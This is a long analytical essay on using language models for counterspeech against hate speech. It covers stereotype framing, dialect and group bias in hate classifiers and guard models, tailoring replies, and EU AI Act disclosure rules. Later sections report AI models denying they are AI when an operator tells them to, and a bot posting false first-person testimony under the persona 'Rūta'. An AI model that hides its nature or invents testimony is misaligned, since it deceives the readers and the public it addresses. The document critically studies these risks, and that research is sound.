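Generic statements are hard to argue with because they allow for exceptions. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* explains that one boy who dislikes trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". Generics also present a quality as lasting and the group as a coherent whole. This makes the counterexamples that Mun and colleagues wanted more of less effective. Someone who thinks women are bad at maths can admire a famous woman mathematician and call her an exception.

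Generics may encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature, even when what they say is kind. *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* (Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, 2026) recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their 3- to 5-year-old children. The children of parents who used more generics held more essentialist and stereotyped beliefs, even when the generics were neutral or went against the stereotype. The study did not assign parents a way of talking, so families who generalise more may differ in other ways too. The finding also may not apply to adults reading a comment thread.

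Benitez and colleagues suggest that "That girl is great at soccer!" may work better than "Girls are good at soccer too!" The first sentence makes no claim about girls in general. But readers can easily dismiss the girl as an exception, so a counterspeaker might do better to give several examples or a statistic.

A reply can also explain where a difference comes from. Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues note in *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs* that generics have less influence when people see a group's traits as the product of outside conditions. A reply about maths could cite *No intrinsic gender differences in children's earliest numerical abilities*, which lists studies in which teachers encouraged boys more than girls to ask and answer questions, and in which parents who thought men better at maths rated their sons' ability above their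 daughters', even after the researchers allowed for the children's actual scores. But "Girls do worse because teachers favour boys" concedes that girls do worse, which may not be true. It is safer to explain why people hold the stereotype.

A better reply to the original comment might be "About seven million American pupils took state maths tests, and girls and boys did equally well." It states a fact, treats neither gender as the standard and makes no claim about anyone's nature. It also limits the claim to American pupils. According to *The Relation Between Gender Egalitarian Values and Gender Differences in Academic Achievement*, girls do better on average at maths in some countries and boys in others, so the same claim about the whole world could be wrong.

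### Telling the model what kind of stereotype it faces

A newer method gives the model a description of the stereotype before it writes. Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, which came out in September, call part of this description the scope, meaning how strongly a message generalises. They distinguish three kinds:

- Universal claims allow no exceptions, as in "All Lithuanians keep to themselves."
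- Majority claims cover most of a group, and include plain generics such as "Lithuanians keep to themselves."
- Essentialist claims present the trait as inborn or fixed, as in "Lithuanians are unfriendly by nature."

In principle, different versions of a stereotype call for different answers. One sociable Lithuanian is enough to refute the claim that all Lithuanians are unsociable. Answering the claim that most are unsociable requires figures, and answering the claim that they are unsociable by nature requires another explanation of the behaviour.

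The team started with 496 hateful messages in English and human translations of them into Spanish and Italian. Three native speakers of each language labelled the scope of every stereotype, whether the message stated or implied it, and which of six trait types it involved, such as intellectual inferiority or economic drain. A separate model wrote the implied stereotype as a short sentence, which two people corrected. Five small open models were then given different amounts of this information and answered the messages.

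Three models scored all the replies, and Ministral's scored best. Three native speakers of each language then read Ministral's replies to 25 messages, scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities and picked a favourite for each message.

| What the model received | English | Spanish | Italian | Times chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message | 3.89 | 3.57 | 3.82 | 11 |
| The message and the implied stereotype | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.56 | 10 |
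| The message and the labels | 4.53 | 4.43 | 4.21 | 71 |
| All of these | 4.63 | 4.34 | 4.68 | 133 |

The labels helped in all three languages. The model judges also preferred replies written with the labels for every combination of language and model. Adding only the implied stereotype did not help, which is surprising because replies that attacked it got the best cogency ratings in Bonaldi and colleagues' study, though their advantage was not significant. The results may differ because the 2024 prompt included an instruction to focus on the implied stereotype, while the 2026 prompt only supplied it.

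It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from scope, because the team always supplied the scope label together with the others. The model also got no advice on how to answer each kind of claim. People did the labelling, so the experiment does not show that an automated system could work without them. The annotators agreed well on scope but less well on whether a message contained a stereotype.

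Higher factuality scores in this study don't necessarily mean truer replies. The scores depended mainly on the number of specific facts, and the model judges were given only the hateful message and the reply, with no source to check the facts against. In the published examples, the replies written with the most information also tend to be much longer.

Some of the high-scoring replies contain faults that counterspeech should avoid. One hateful message called any woman who wants an abortion a vulgar name. It did not mention crime, but the annotators had labelled it "moral and criminal threat". Ministral's English reply, apparently influenced by that label, cited unnamed "studies" to say that over 90% of American abortions involve women with no history of criminal behaviour. The reply was meant to defend these women but raised the idea that they might be criminals, and the model judges gave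 it 4.89 out of 5.

Another message complained about women who object to discrimination at work. Given all the information, Ministral answered that women "reinvest 90% of those earnings back into their families and communities". The figure is suspiciously round, and the reply relies on a flattering stereotype of women as selfless providers, but it scored 4.94. A Spanish reply written without any labels defended women by asking whether an anti-gay slur also applies to men who choose not to have children. It got full marks for safety, the score meant to measure respectful tone.

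These examples don't show how common such faults are, and Damo and colleagues say that people should oversee any system of this kind. But they show that a reply can score highly or sound polite and still contain a stereotype. The ratings also record what people and models thought of the replies. To learn whether the replies weaken a stereotype, researchers would have to show them to readers and ask what those readers believe about the group, as Chestnut and Markman did with a few plain sentences about maths.

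## Unequal treatment by gender, dialect and group

A system can write a well-worded reply and still treat some groups unfairly. Good Neighbours' bot might rebuke people more often because of their dialect, talk down to older men, or write weaker replies when an insult is aimed at disabled people.

### Whose comments get a reply

An automatic system first has to decide which comments are hateful, and classifiers have long made more mistakes with some dialects than with others. The best-documented case is African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises two studies from 2019. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, and all the classifiers rated tweets in this dialect as abusive more often than tweets in standard American English.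 Sap and colleagues found that such tweets were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. Part of the problem lay with the people who labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in.

The labellers' gender can also affect how they label comments. Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which women and men sometimes disagreed about whether implicitly sexist comments were hateful, but not about explicitly sexist ones.

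Sabadin and colleagues argue that classifiers go wrong because they judge how a comment looks instead of what it does. They gave five freely available systems two kinds of test comment in 11 languages. Some were harmless but resembled hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult in order to reject it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. These are some of the results for the two largest systems, which are both guard models (language models trained to spot harmful text):

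| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard missed 77% of hateful comments in Hindi, so a reply bot that relied on it would leave most of them unanswered. It would still look fair to Hindi speakers if judged only by false alarms, because it flagged fewer harmless comments in Hindi than in any other language. In Arabic, PolyGuard often flagged harmless comments and missed hateful ones. Individual native speakers averaged 86% accuracy across the two types of Arabic comment, so most were clear enough to classify.

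The harmless comments were deliberately tricky, so these error rates are much higher than one would expect in an ordinary comment thread. Also, the guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops detectors of the kind the paper recommends, but they did not test its products, and they released their code.

Classifiers sometimes mistake counterspeech for hate. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, explain this with the difference between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses a stereotype, while someone who writes that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it to reject it. GPT-4 classed 8.9% of expert-written counterspeech as hate speech, and Perspective's toxicity score, which Bär and colleagues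 used on X, wrongly flagged 20%. The smallest guard model that Sabadin and colleagues tested, released in 2025, flagged about 65% of the counterspeech in their harder set of sentences.

If two charities ran reply bots with this fault in the same thread, each bot might misclassify the other's replies as hate speech and post rebuttals to them.

Better instructions can help. Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4 then misjudged only 1.6% of the counterspeech, while the share of real hate it caught fell slightly, from 80% to 78%.

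The same remedy may not work for every confusion of this kind. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. Giving the models explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. Systems built for moderation were not reliably better than general-purpose ones. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) also attributes the errors of AutoMod, the filter that the streaming site Twitch offers its users, to a poor grasp of context.

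Switching to another guard model could change who gets rebuked. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard agreed only moderately with two other guard models, scoring 0.34 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is not about hate, because Llama-Guard also gives heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property.

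### How false alarms become unwanted replies

Suppose the newspaper's site receives 10,000 comments in dialect A and 10,000 in dialect B, and 100 in each dialect are hateful. The classifier catches 80 of the hateful comments in each dialect, but it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless comments in dialect A and 4% of those in dialect B. The bot replies to every flagged comment.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
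|---|---|---|
| Replies to hateful comments | 80 | 80 |
| Replies to harmless comments | 198 | 396 |
| All replies | 278 | 476 |
| Share of replies sent by mistake | 71% | 83% |

These figures are invented, but the twofold gap matches the largest that Sap and colleagues found. The two groups are equally hateful, yet speakers of dialect B get 71% more replies. If the errors were independent, someone who posted 20 harmless comments would have a 33% chance of getting at least one rebuke if they wrote in dialect A and a 56% chance if they wrote in dialect B.

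Most replies in both groups go to people who have done nothing wrong, because harmless comments are much more common. This also happens in real data. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that even among the tweets that classifiers scored as most hateful, many were not hateful.

A mistaken reply is also more public than most moderation errors. Hiding a harmless comment is unfair to its author, but answering it as hate speech publicly accuses the author of bigotry. Bystanders would see speakers of dialect B rebuked far more often and might conclude that they are more hateful, in which case the system would have spread a stereotype even if none of its replies contained one.

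This problem is hard to correct. If the operator makes the classifier less sensitive, it will miss more real hate, including hate aimed at speakers of dialect B. Setting a separate threshold for each dialect would require software to infer every commenter's dialect, which may amount to inferring their race. Having a person approve each reply seems safer, provided they understand the dialect.

### Replies written for a man, a woman or an older reader

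An operator might want to tailor each reply to the person who wrote the hateful comment. Doğanç and Markov (2023) tried this with age and gender in *From Generic to Personalized*. They used 5,003 hateful messages, each paired with a reply that charity staff had helped to write. Commercial software guessed from the wording whether each message's author was male or female and older or younger than 25. The researchers kept the 913 messages for which they thought age and gender mattered, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the replies to suit the supposed author.

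One reply rewritten by GPT-3.5 told a young man, "As a man, you have the power to contribute" to an equal society. The prompt included example replies for the model to follow. One told an older man that he might have "grown up in a different time", and another told a young woman that the media "can be overwhelming". So some of the condescension was already in the prompt.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 invent a fuller profile of each hateful message's author, based on the same two guesses and the message itself. One profile described "Paul", whose society had taught him that men make the decisions. They used these profiles to train GPT-2, a much weaker model, and its replies ranked last.

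Three master's students ranked seven replies to each of 30 messages by how personalised and engaging they were. They preferred GPT-3.5's personalised version to the expert-written reply in 86% of comparisons. But a reply that mentions the reader's age or gender will seem more personalised, and nobody tested whether it was more persuasive. The earlier chatbot and Reddit experiments suggest that any gain in persuasiveness would be small, while a wrong guess about the reader could lead the bot to tell a 22-year-old woman, for example, that she grew up in a different time.

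Men and women, or older and younger people, might react differently to the same reply. Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, showed 1,247 Americans ten short social-media-style exchanges. For some participants, five of the exchanges contained a stereotype about women and an answer from ChatGPT. The answer either gave facts that contradicted the stereotype or said that anyone can have the trait. Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how much longer people take to sort words when women's names share a key with career words instead of family words.

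Neither kind of answer significantly changed the average result, and participants' stated views hardly differed between the groups. Yet participants rated the answers 63 or 64 out of 100 for effectiveness, so judging replies by how convincing they seem, as many studies of counterspeech do, could be misleading.

The results varied by age and gender. After reading factual answers, people over 35 showed a weaker association between women and family than the control group (p = 0.01), while younger women showed a stronger one (p = 0.09). The paper reports both differences as significant, but the second does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05, and the team compared many subgroups, which makes chance findings more likely. An operator would need much better evidence before giving facts to older readers and withholding them from young women. Even the more reliable finding, for people over 35, is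 limited because the test measures reaction times and its results did not correlate with what people said they believed.

The answers were also rather poor, and better ones might have had more effect. Two of the five factual answers said women are "just as" assertive or safe at driving as men, which treats men as the standard. Another responded to the claim that women are bad at science by defending "all individuals who struggle with science", which partly concedes the claim. The team did not check whether the supposed facts were true.

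The people who approve replies may favor those written by someone of their own gender. *Counter Hate Speech in Social Media* (2022) describes an experiment in which people said they would use 47% of the replies written by someone of their own gender, but only 32% of the others. A charity whose reviewers are all men might keep discarding replies that women would have chosen.

Replies can still differ from person to person. People routinely adapt what they say to their listeners, and this is often a form of respect. Someone who complains in Spanish should get an answer in Spanish, and a stock message can feel more dismissive than one that responds to what the person said.

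Tailoring a reply differs from stereotyping mainly in where the information about the reader comes from. If a commenter mentions his daughter's maths exam, a reply can mention it too. If software guesses that he is an older man and the model infers other details from that, the reply depends on a belief about older men in general. The language and examples can suit the reader, but everyone should get equally good evidence and equal courtesy.

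An operator can test for unequal treatment by submitting the same comment twice, changing only the author's stated gender. Using different examples in the two replies might be harmless. But if women consistently get reassurance and men get statistics, the system is stereotyping its readers, even if each reply is polite.

### Which groups get a good defence

The operator can also change the reply's voice by giving the model a persona. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain prompt with prompts that made the model an NGO worker or a compassionate NGO worker. Three models answered the 5,003 messages that Doğanç and Markov had started from, along with 2,000 tweets from a collection about women and immigrants. The table shows the average length of the replies to the 5,003 messages and the share of those replies that a hate-speech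 classifier flagged.

| Model | Plain prompt | NGO worker | Compassionate NGO worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72 words, 2.99% flagged | 89 words, 3.00% flagged | 101 words, 1.48% flagged |
| Command R7B | 65 words, 5.61% flagged | 93 words, 4.79% flagged | 98 words, 2.22% flagged |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 words, 0.20% flagged | 106 words, 0.17% flagged | 122 words, 0.12% flagged |

The replies that charity staff had worked on averaged 25 words, and an American pupil of about 14 could read them. The models' replies generally required college-level reading skills, which could exclude some of the people they were meant to defend. Both persona prompts asked for a "concise" reply, but the replies got longer. The compassionate ones were the longest and the easiest to read, so asking for warmth may lead to plainer language. Making every reply easy to read would be fairer than guessing which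 readers need simpler words.

The results for tone are hard to interpret because the measuring tools gave conflicting results. One classified 99% of GPT-4o mini's compassionate replies to the first set as positive, while another classified 84% of the same replies as neutral. The models' replies mostly expressed caring and approval, whereas curiosity was among the main emotions only in the expert replies. This may mean that the models rarely asked hateful commenters real questions.

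The classifier flagged fewer replies written with the compassionate prompt, but many of the flags were false alarms of the kind Gligorić and colleagues describe. It gave a hate score of 0.89 out of 1 to a reply that called "Jews run the world" a baseless stereotype. It gave 0.93 to a much worse reply, in which Command R7B referred to gay men by a slur and then praised them as a "diverse and vibrant community". A charity that relied on these scores could barely tell the two replies apart.

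Command R7B also often replied to comments containing sexist insults as if it were the woman under attack, with lines such as "I am a person of value and worth", although nobody had asked it to. An honest operator could therefore end up posting false testimony like Rūta's, particularly when trying to defend women.

Ngueajio and colleagues did not compare how well the models defended different groups, but Gligorić and colleagues' results suggest how a gap could arise. GPT-4 wrongly classed 12.2% of replies defending Jews as hate speech, compared with 9.1% for people of colour, 4.8% for Muslims, 1.2% for women and 0.8% for migrants. If Good Neighbours used GPT-4 to screen replies for hate speech before posting, it would wrongly block replies defending Jews about 16 times as often as replies defending migrants, though the charity might think it was only being careful.

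Models also have more examples to learn from for some groups than for others. The dataset that Ngueajio and colleagues and Doğanç and Markov both used has 1,335 pairs of messages and replies about Muslims but only 220 about disabled people. The style of human replies also varies by group. *Thou shalt not hate* (2018) found that humour was more common in replies defending LGBT people, and a positive tone in replies defending Jews. A model trained on such replies might joke about one group's troubles and treat another's more seriously.

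Some variation is useful, because different insults need different answers. In *Beyond Generic Responses*, adding markers for the targeted group to a model's vocabulary made its replies more relevant, according to automatic measures and an AI judge. But a label can also mislead, as the one about crime seems to have done in Damo and colleagues' study.

That study covered only English, Spanish and Italian, so its results may not extend to Arabic or Hindi, where the guard models did worst. Speakers of less well-served languages may also need counterspeech more. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates from platforms' reported moderator numbers that posts in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated on Twitter.

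### What the models associate with gender and dialect

Unequal replies could also come from associations that a model learned in training. UNESCO's *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024) found that one model gave women domestic roles about four times as often as men. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that models matched writers of texts in African American English with less prestigious jobs than writers of texts in standard American English, even though the texts did not mention race.

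The models in those studies are now old, but the dialect problem persists. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) measured how strongly ten models linked negative adjectives with different dialects. Nine of the ten showed raised negative associations for African American English in a scenario about neighbours, and all ten did in a scenario about roommates. The models came from several parts of the world, so an operator could not avoid the problem by choosing one developed outside the United States.

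These tests did not involve counterspeech, and a model that links a dialect with unpleasant neighbours may still write fair replies to people who use that dialect. Researchers could test this directly by writing the same hateful comment in both dialects, collecting many replies to each version, and checking whether one gets more warnings and the other more explanations. They could also write the same comment about groups of different genders or ethnicities and compare how well the replies defend each group.

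Bias could also affect which draft the operator posts. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English, and they often preferred the mainstream version of a text. They also favoured answers that steered the conversation toward mainstream English, even when the person had written in African American English. Kronfeld and colleagues and the Zurich team used automated judges to rank replies. If an operator used a biased reward model in the same way, it might discard the drafts closest to the readers' own dialect.

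Volunteers could lose their own voice in the same way. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) names the problem in its title. A Black volunteer might write a reply in the dialect people on the thread use, accept the model's suggested edit, and post something that sounds as if an outsider wrote it.

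## Disclosure: what the law requires and what labels do

Someone reading a single reply cannot see the classifier's error rate, the drafts the system rejected or the sponsor. The most common remedy is a notice telling readers that they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required such notices in many cases since 2 August 2026, but a reply service can often avoid them under the law's exceptions.

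### What applies in December 2026

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer or run it under their own name, from deployers, who use one. A charity that builds its own reply bot is both. Three parts of Article 50 matter for counterspeech:

- Article 50(1) makes providers design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
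- Article 50(2) makes providers mark generated text in a form that software can detect, though readers may not see it.
- Article 50(4) makes deployers visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need no label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act on 27 July but barely changed these duties. It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, a deadline that has now passed. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Those rules could cover a bot built to sway an election.

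Breaking Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities enforce most of the article, but the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of systems built into very large platforms, presumably including Grok on X.

The fullest interpretation of these rules is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said that the guidelines would apply only once the Commission had formally adopted them in every language. By 5 November, the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency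 obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and listed all 24 language versions except the Romanian.

### Three versions of one reply service

Suppose Good Neighbours is a charity in an EU country and has built its own system. What it must tell people depends on who sends the reply:

| Version | Must the commenter learn that an AI is replying? | Must the reply carry a label that everyone can see? |
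|---|---|---|
| A bot posts automatically | Yes | Yes, if the reply informs the public on a matter of public interest |
| Staff approve and send drafts | No, if they review them properly | No, if they check the substance and the charity takes public responsibility |
| Volunteers use suggestions | No, because a person is replying | As for staff if they act for the charity; no if they act purely for themselves |

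**The automatic bot.** The guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. The article applies even to a single exchange, including one the bot starts. The notice that the user is dealing with an AI has to appear in the exchange itself. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the bot an "assistant". The charity would struggle to argue that the bot is obviously a machine, because the Commission limits that exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". The charity must also design the bot to disclose what it is when someone asks.

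Article 50(1) gives bystanders less protection because it concerns the people who interact with the system. Bystanders depend on Article 50(4), which covers anyone who sees the text. The reply "Four of the eleven flood wardens are Lithuanian" probably needs a label, since matters of public interest can be local and can include fundamental rights. The joke about the sandbags might not need one, because the Commission excludes short texts that don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts.

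**Drafts approved by staff.** A charity can leave off the label only if someone with relevant knowledge has examined the substance of the draft and at least checked its facts. A quick look is not enough. The exemption lapses if software then substantially rewrites the approved text. The charity also has to make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

Staff who posted approved drafts through the "Rūta" profile would therefore probably lose the exemption, because the profile hides the charity. But if they wrote every word themselves, Article 50 would not apply to the false profile.

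**Suggestions for volunteers.** The Commission puts text auto-completion outside Article 50(1). The charity's labelling duty still covers volunteers who post on its behalf, so their review has to meet the same standard as the staff's. Someone who uses the tool in a purely personal capacity has no such duty. The version of the tool most likely to change the writer's own opinions is therefore the least strictly regulated, and Article 50 does not require the charity to tell volunteers about the brochure in the prompt.

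The housing company may have no duties under any version. In the Commission's example, a company that commissions an advertising agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. A sponsor that pays Good Neighbours and leaves the details to the charity seems to be in a similar position. If the company dictated the prompt, it would be harder to argue that it has no duties.

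The Act also exempts systems developed and run solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI's voice from a human's. A repeat of the r/changemyview experiment in the EU might qualify, although data protection law and research ethics would still apply.

### When the Act bans manipulation

Disclosure does not make every reply lawful. Article 5 also bans some manipulation outright, and the Digital Omnibus left that part of it unchanged. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

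1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
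5. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even when nobody intends to manipulate. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", its third condition covers effects as well as aims. An operator who keeps whichever drafts spread best, without asking why, could not rely on good intentions alone.

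The last condition is the hardest to meet. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes significant harm mainly as serious damage to physical health, psychological health or financial interests. The "Rūta" replies are clearly deceptive and might persuade someone to drop an objection to the estate, but coming to like a housing estate is not a significant harm. The condition might be met if the replies led people to buy houses that the company knew would flood.

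This high threshold is defensible, because a broader ban could catch ordinary campaigning and the fines are severe. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the prohibitions, puts the maximum at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the threshold leaves most hidden agendas to the disclosure rules.

### California's bot law and Reddit's rules

California's BOT Act, which took effect in July 2019, is much narrower than Article 50. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A reply about flood wardens does neither, so Good Neighbours could run an undisclosed bot in California without breaking this law. The law would forbid this if the estate were on the ballot and the replies were meant to win votes for it.

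Reddit's rules are stricter in some places. The site bans impersonation, and r/changemyview bans AI-written comments. A ban is simpler than a label, and it covers drafts that a person has approved. But moderators can enforce it only if they recognise the text, and the Zurich accounts posted on r/changemyview for about four months. The AI Act does not require platforms to label text that they merely carry for other people, though the European Commission encourages them to preserve any labels.

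### The machine, the sponsor and the aim

A reader might want to know whether a machine wrote a reply, who is behind it, and what it is for. Most of the rules cover only the first of these.

| Rule | The machine | The sponsor | The aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Yes, for the person interacting | No | No |
| The Commission's guidance on AI agents | Yes | Whoever the agent acts for | No |
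| Article 50(4) | Yes, unless the human-review exemption applies | No, though using the exemption means naming whoever is editorially responsible | No |
| California's BOT Act | Yes, for sales and votes | No | No |
| r/changemyview | Bans AI comments | No | No |

The guidance on agents, systems that carry out tasks for someone, comes closest to covering sponsors. An agent has to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". A bot that finds and answers hateful comments is plausibly an agent, but it could comply by naming Good Neighbours without disclosing the housing company. The requirement also appears only in the non-binding guidelines, while Article 50(1) itself mentions only the machine.

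Under Article 50(4), the charity can leave out the AI label if it reviews the text and makes its own name easy to find. The exemption thus replaces disclosure of AI use with disclosure of who is responsible for the reply. This may be better for readers worried about hidden agendas, because knowing that a charity is responsible for a reply is often more useful than knowing that software drafted it.

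Other laws may fill part of the gap. EU consumer law prohibits misleading omissions about a product, and separate EU rules require paid political advertising to identify its sponsor. Neither would easily cover a reply that defends Lithuanians and never mentions the estate.

A short label can cover all three points, for example "Automated reply from Good Neighbours, funded by a company seeking permission to build here." Experiments on labels have mostly tested only the disclosure that a reply is automated.

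### Do AI labels make a message less persuasive?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave people messages about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

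In other experiments, people responded less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. The gap was widest when the label credited a human expert. In another experiment, people liked GPT-3's messages about vaccines less when the label named an AI instead of a human authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

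The evidence that disclosure lowers trust in counterspeech specifically is weaker. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* warns that replies that seem machine-made can lose credibility, and that people may react badly if they feel deceived or dismissed. Bär and colleagues suspected something similar on X, but neither team compared labelled replies with unlabelled ones. Someone who discovers that an apparent person is a bot has been deceived, and that could annoy them far more than a label would have.

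These findings are compatible, because people can think less of a source and still accept what it tells them. In one experiment in the survey, learning that an AI had written some advice made people rate the source as less competent, but it did not change how good they thought the advice was or whether they planned to use it. Participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments also knew they were talking to an AI, and many still changed their minds about conspiracy theories.

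The studies also measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues measured how far people's views moved, while participants in the experiment with identical arguments judged how persuasive those arguments were. The two measures can give different results, as they did in Kiritchenko and colleagues' test of replies to sexist stereotypes.

The effect of a label probably also depends on the kind of message. Readers can judge an argument about policy without knowing who wrote it, but "It really hurts to read this" needs someone who can be hurt. A label would therefore probably make the line about the flood wardens only slightly less persuasive, while "Rūta" would lose nearly all her influence. No study discussed here has tested this directly. A good experiment would show bystanders factual, empathetic and first-person replies, with and without a label, and measure what they think of the group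 and the charity afterwards.

If labels really do make factual replies only slightly less persuasive, an honest charity has a weak excuse for leaving them out. The same result suggests that labels will do little to protect readers from a slanted argument. People may still reasonably want to know whether they are talking to a machine, even if the answer wouldn't change their mind. But a label that discloses only the use of AI gives readers no reason to check whether a housing company is behind the reply.

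### Asking a bot whether it is a bot

Readers who see no label can ask whether they are talking to an AI. UK government researchers tested how well this works in *REALITYTEST* (2026). They collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who were told to imagine an ambiguous conversation and find out whether the other side was human. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?"), requested something hard for a machine, or never raised the matter explicitly.

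In dating scenarios, people asked directly less often whether they were talking to software, perhaps because the question would insult a real match. For the same reason, few people would want to ask "Rūta", who might be a real Lithuanian mother.

The researchers then asked the direct questions of 17 text models playing roles such as a customer service agent, without telling the models whether to disclose. Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 86% and GPT-4o 13%, and the lowest rate was 8%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Models also disclosed less often where an honest answer would matter most, in scenarios such as scams where the operator was deceiving someone.

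An operator can easily make a model less likely to disclose that it is an AI. When the team added an instruction never to admit to being an AI, the disclosure rate fell to between 3% and 27% in the six text and speech models that had done best. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90%, with no role or instruction, to below 5%. Marcus Hutchins's prompt, which told his bot that it was human, was close to such an instruction.

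None of the scenarios was a public reply to hate speech, and it may be harder to stop newer models from disclosing that they are AI. But the results suggest that an honest answer depends heavily on the operator, who has a reason to prevent one. The Commission's guidelines put the duty to disclose on the provider of the finished system, which is sensible when the provider also writes the prompt. It would help more if model developers made it impossible to switch off disclosure with a one-sentence instruction.

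### Other safeguards

**Human review** can exempt AI-written text from disclosure under Article 50(4). It can stop false claims, but it is less reliable against manipulation and stereotypes. The Zurich researchers' checks let through false testimony about rape, and a reviewer could easily approve "Girls do just as well as boys at math". Fact-checking would also miss a slanted account of the estate if every sentence in it were true.

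Proper review is also slow, so a charity that wants it would have to post far fewer replies than FactFinderAI did, which may be a good thing. Reviewers would do better with specific questions, such as whether the reply makes a claim about a whole group and whether it mentions anything the sponsor wants.

**Bias audits** have better evidence behind them, at least for faults that someone thinks to measure. For example, Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 was mistaking counterspeech for hate, and largely fixed this with better instructions. But an audit that counts only false alarms can mislead people. Such an audit would have made Qwen3Guard look fair to Hindi speakers.

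The European Union's Digital Omnibus makes audits easier but does not require them for a system like this. It lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under safeguards and only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provision expressly does not oblige them to look for bias. Good Neighbours could avoid using sensitive data by testing the bot on invented comments that differ only in dialect or in the group under attack.

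**Limits on profiling** would probably make bots only slightly less persuasive, since personal details barely helped the Zurich bots or Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots. The best evidence that personalisation helps comes from *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, in which crowdworkers preferred some personalised replies, but they judged only how the replies read. A reasonable rule would let the bot read the thread it is answering but not search the commenter's history or guess their age, gender or ethnicity.

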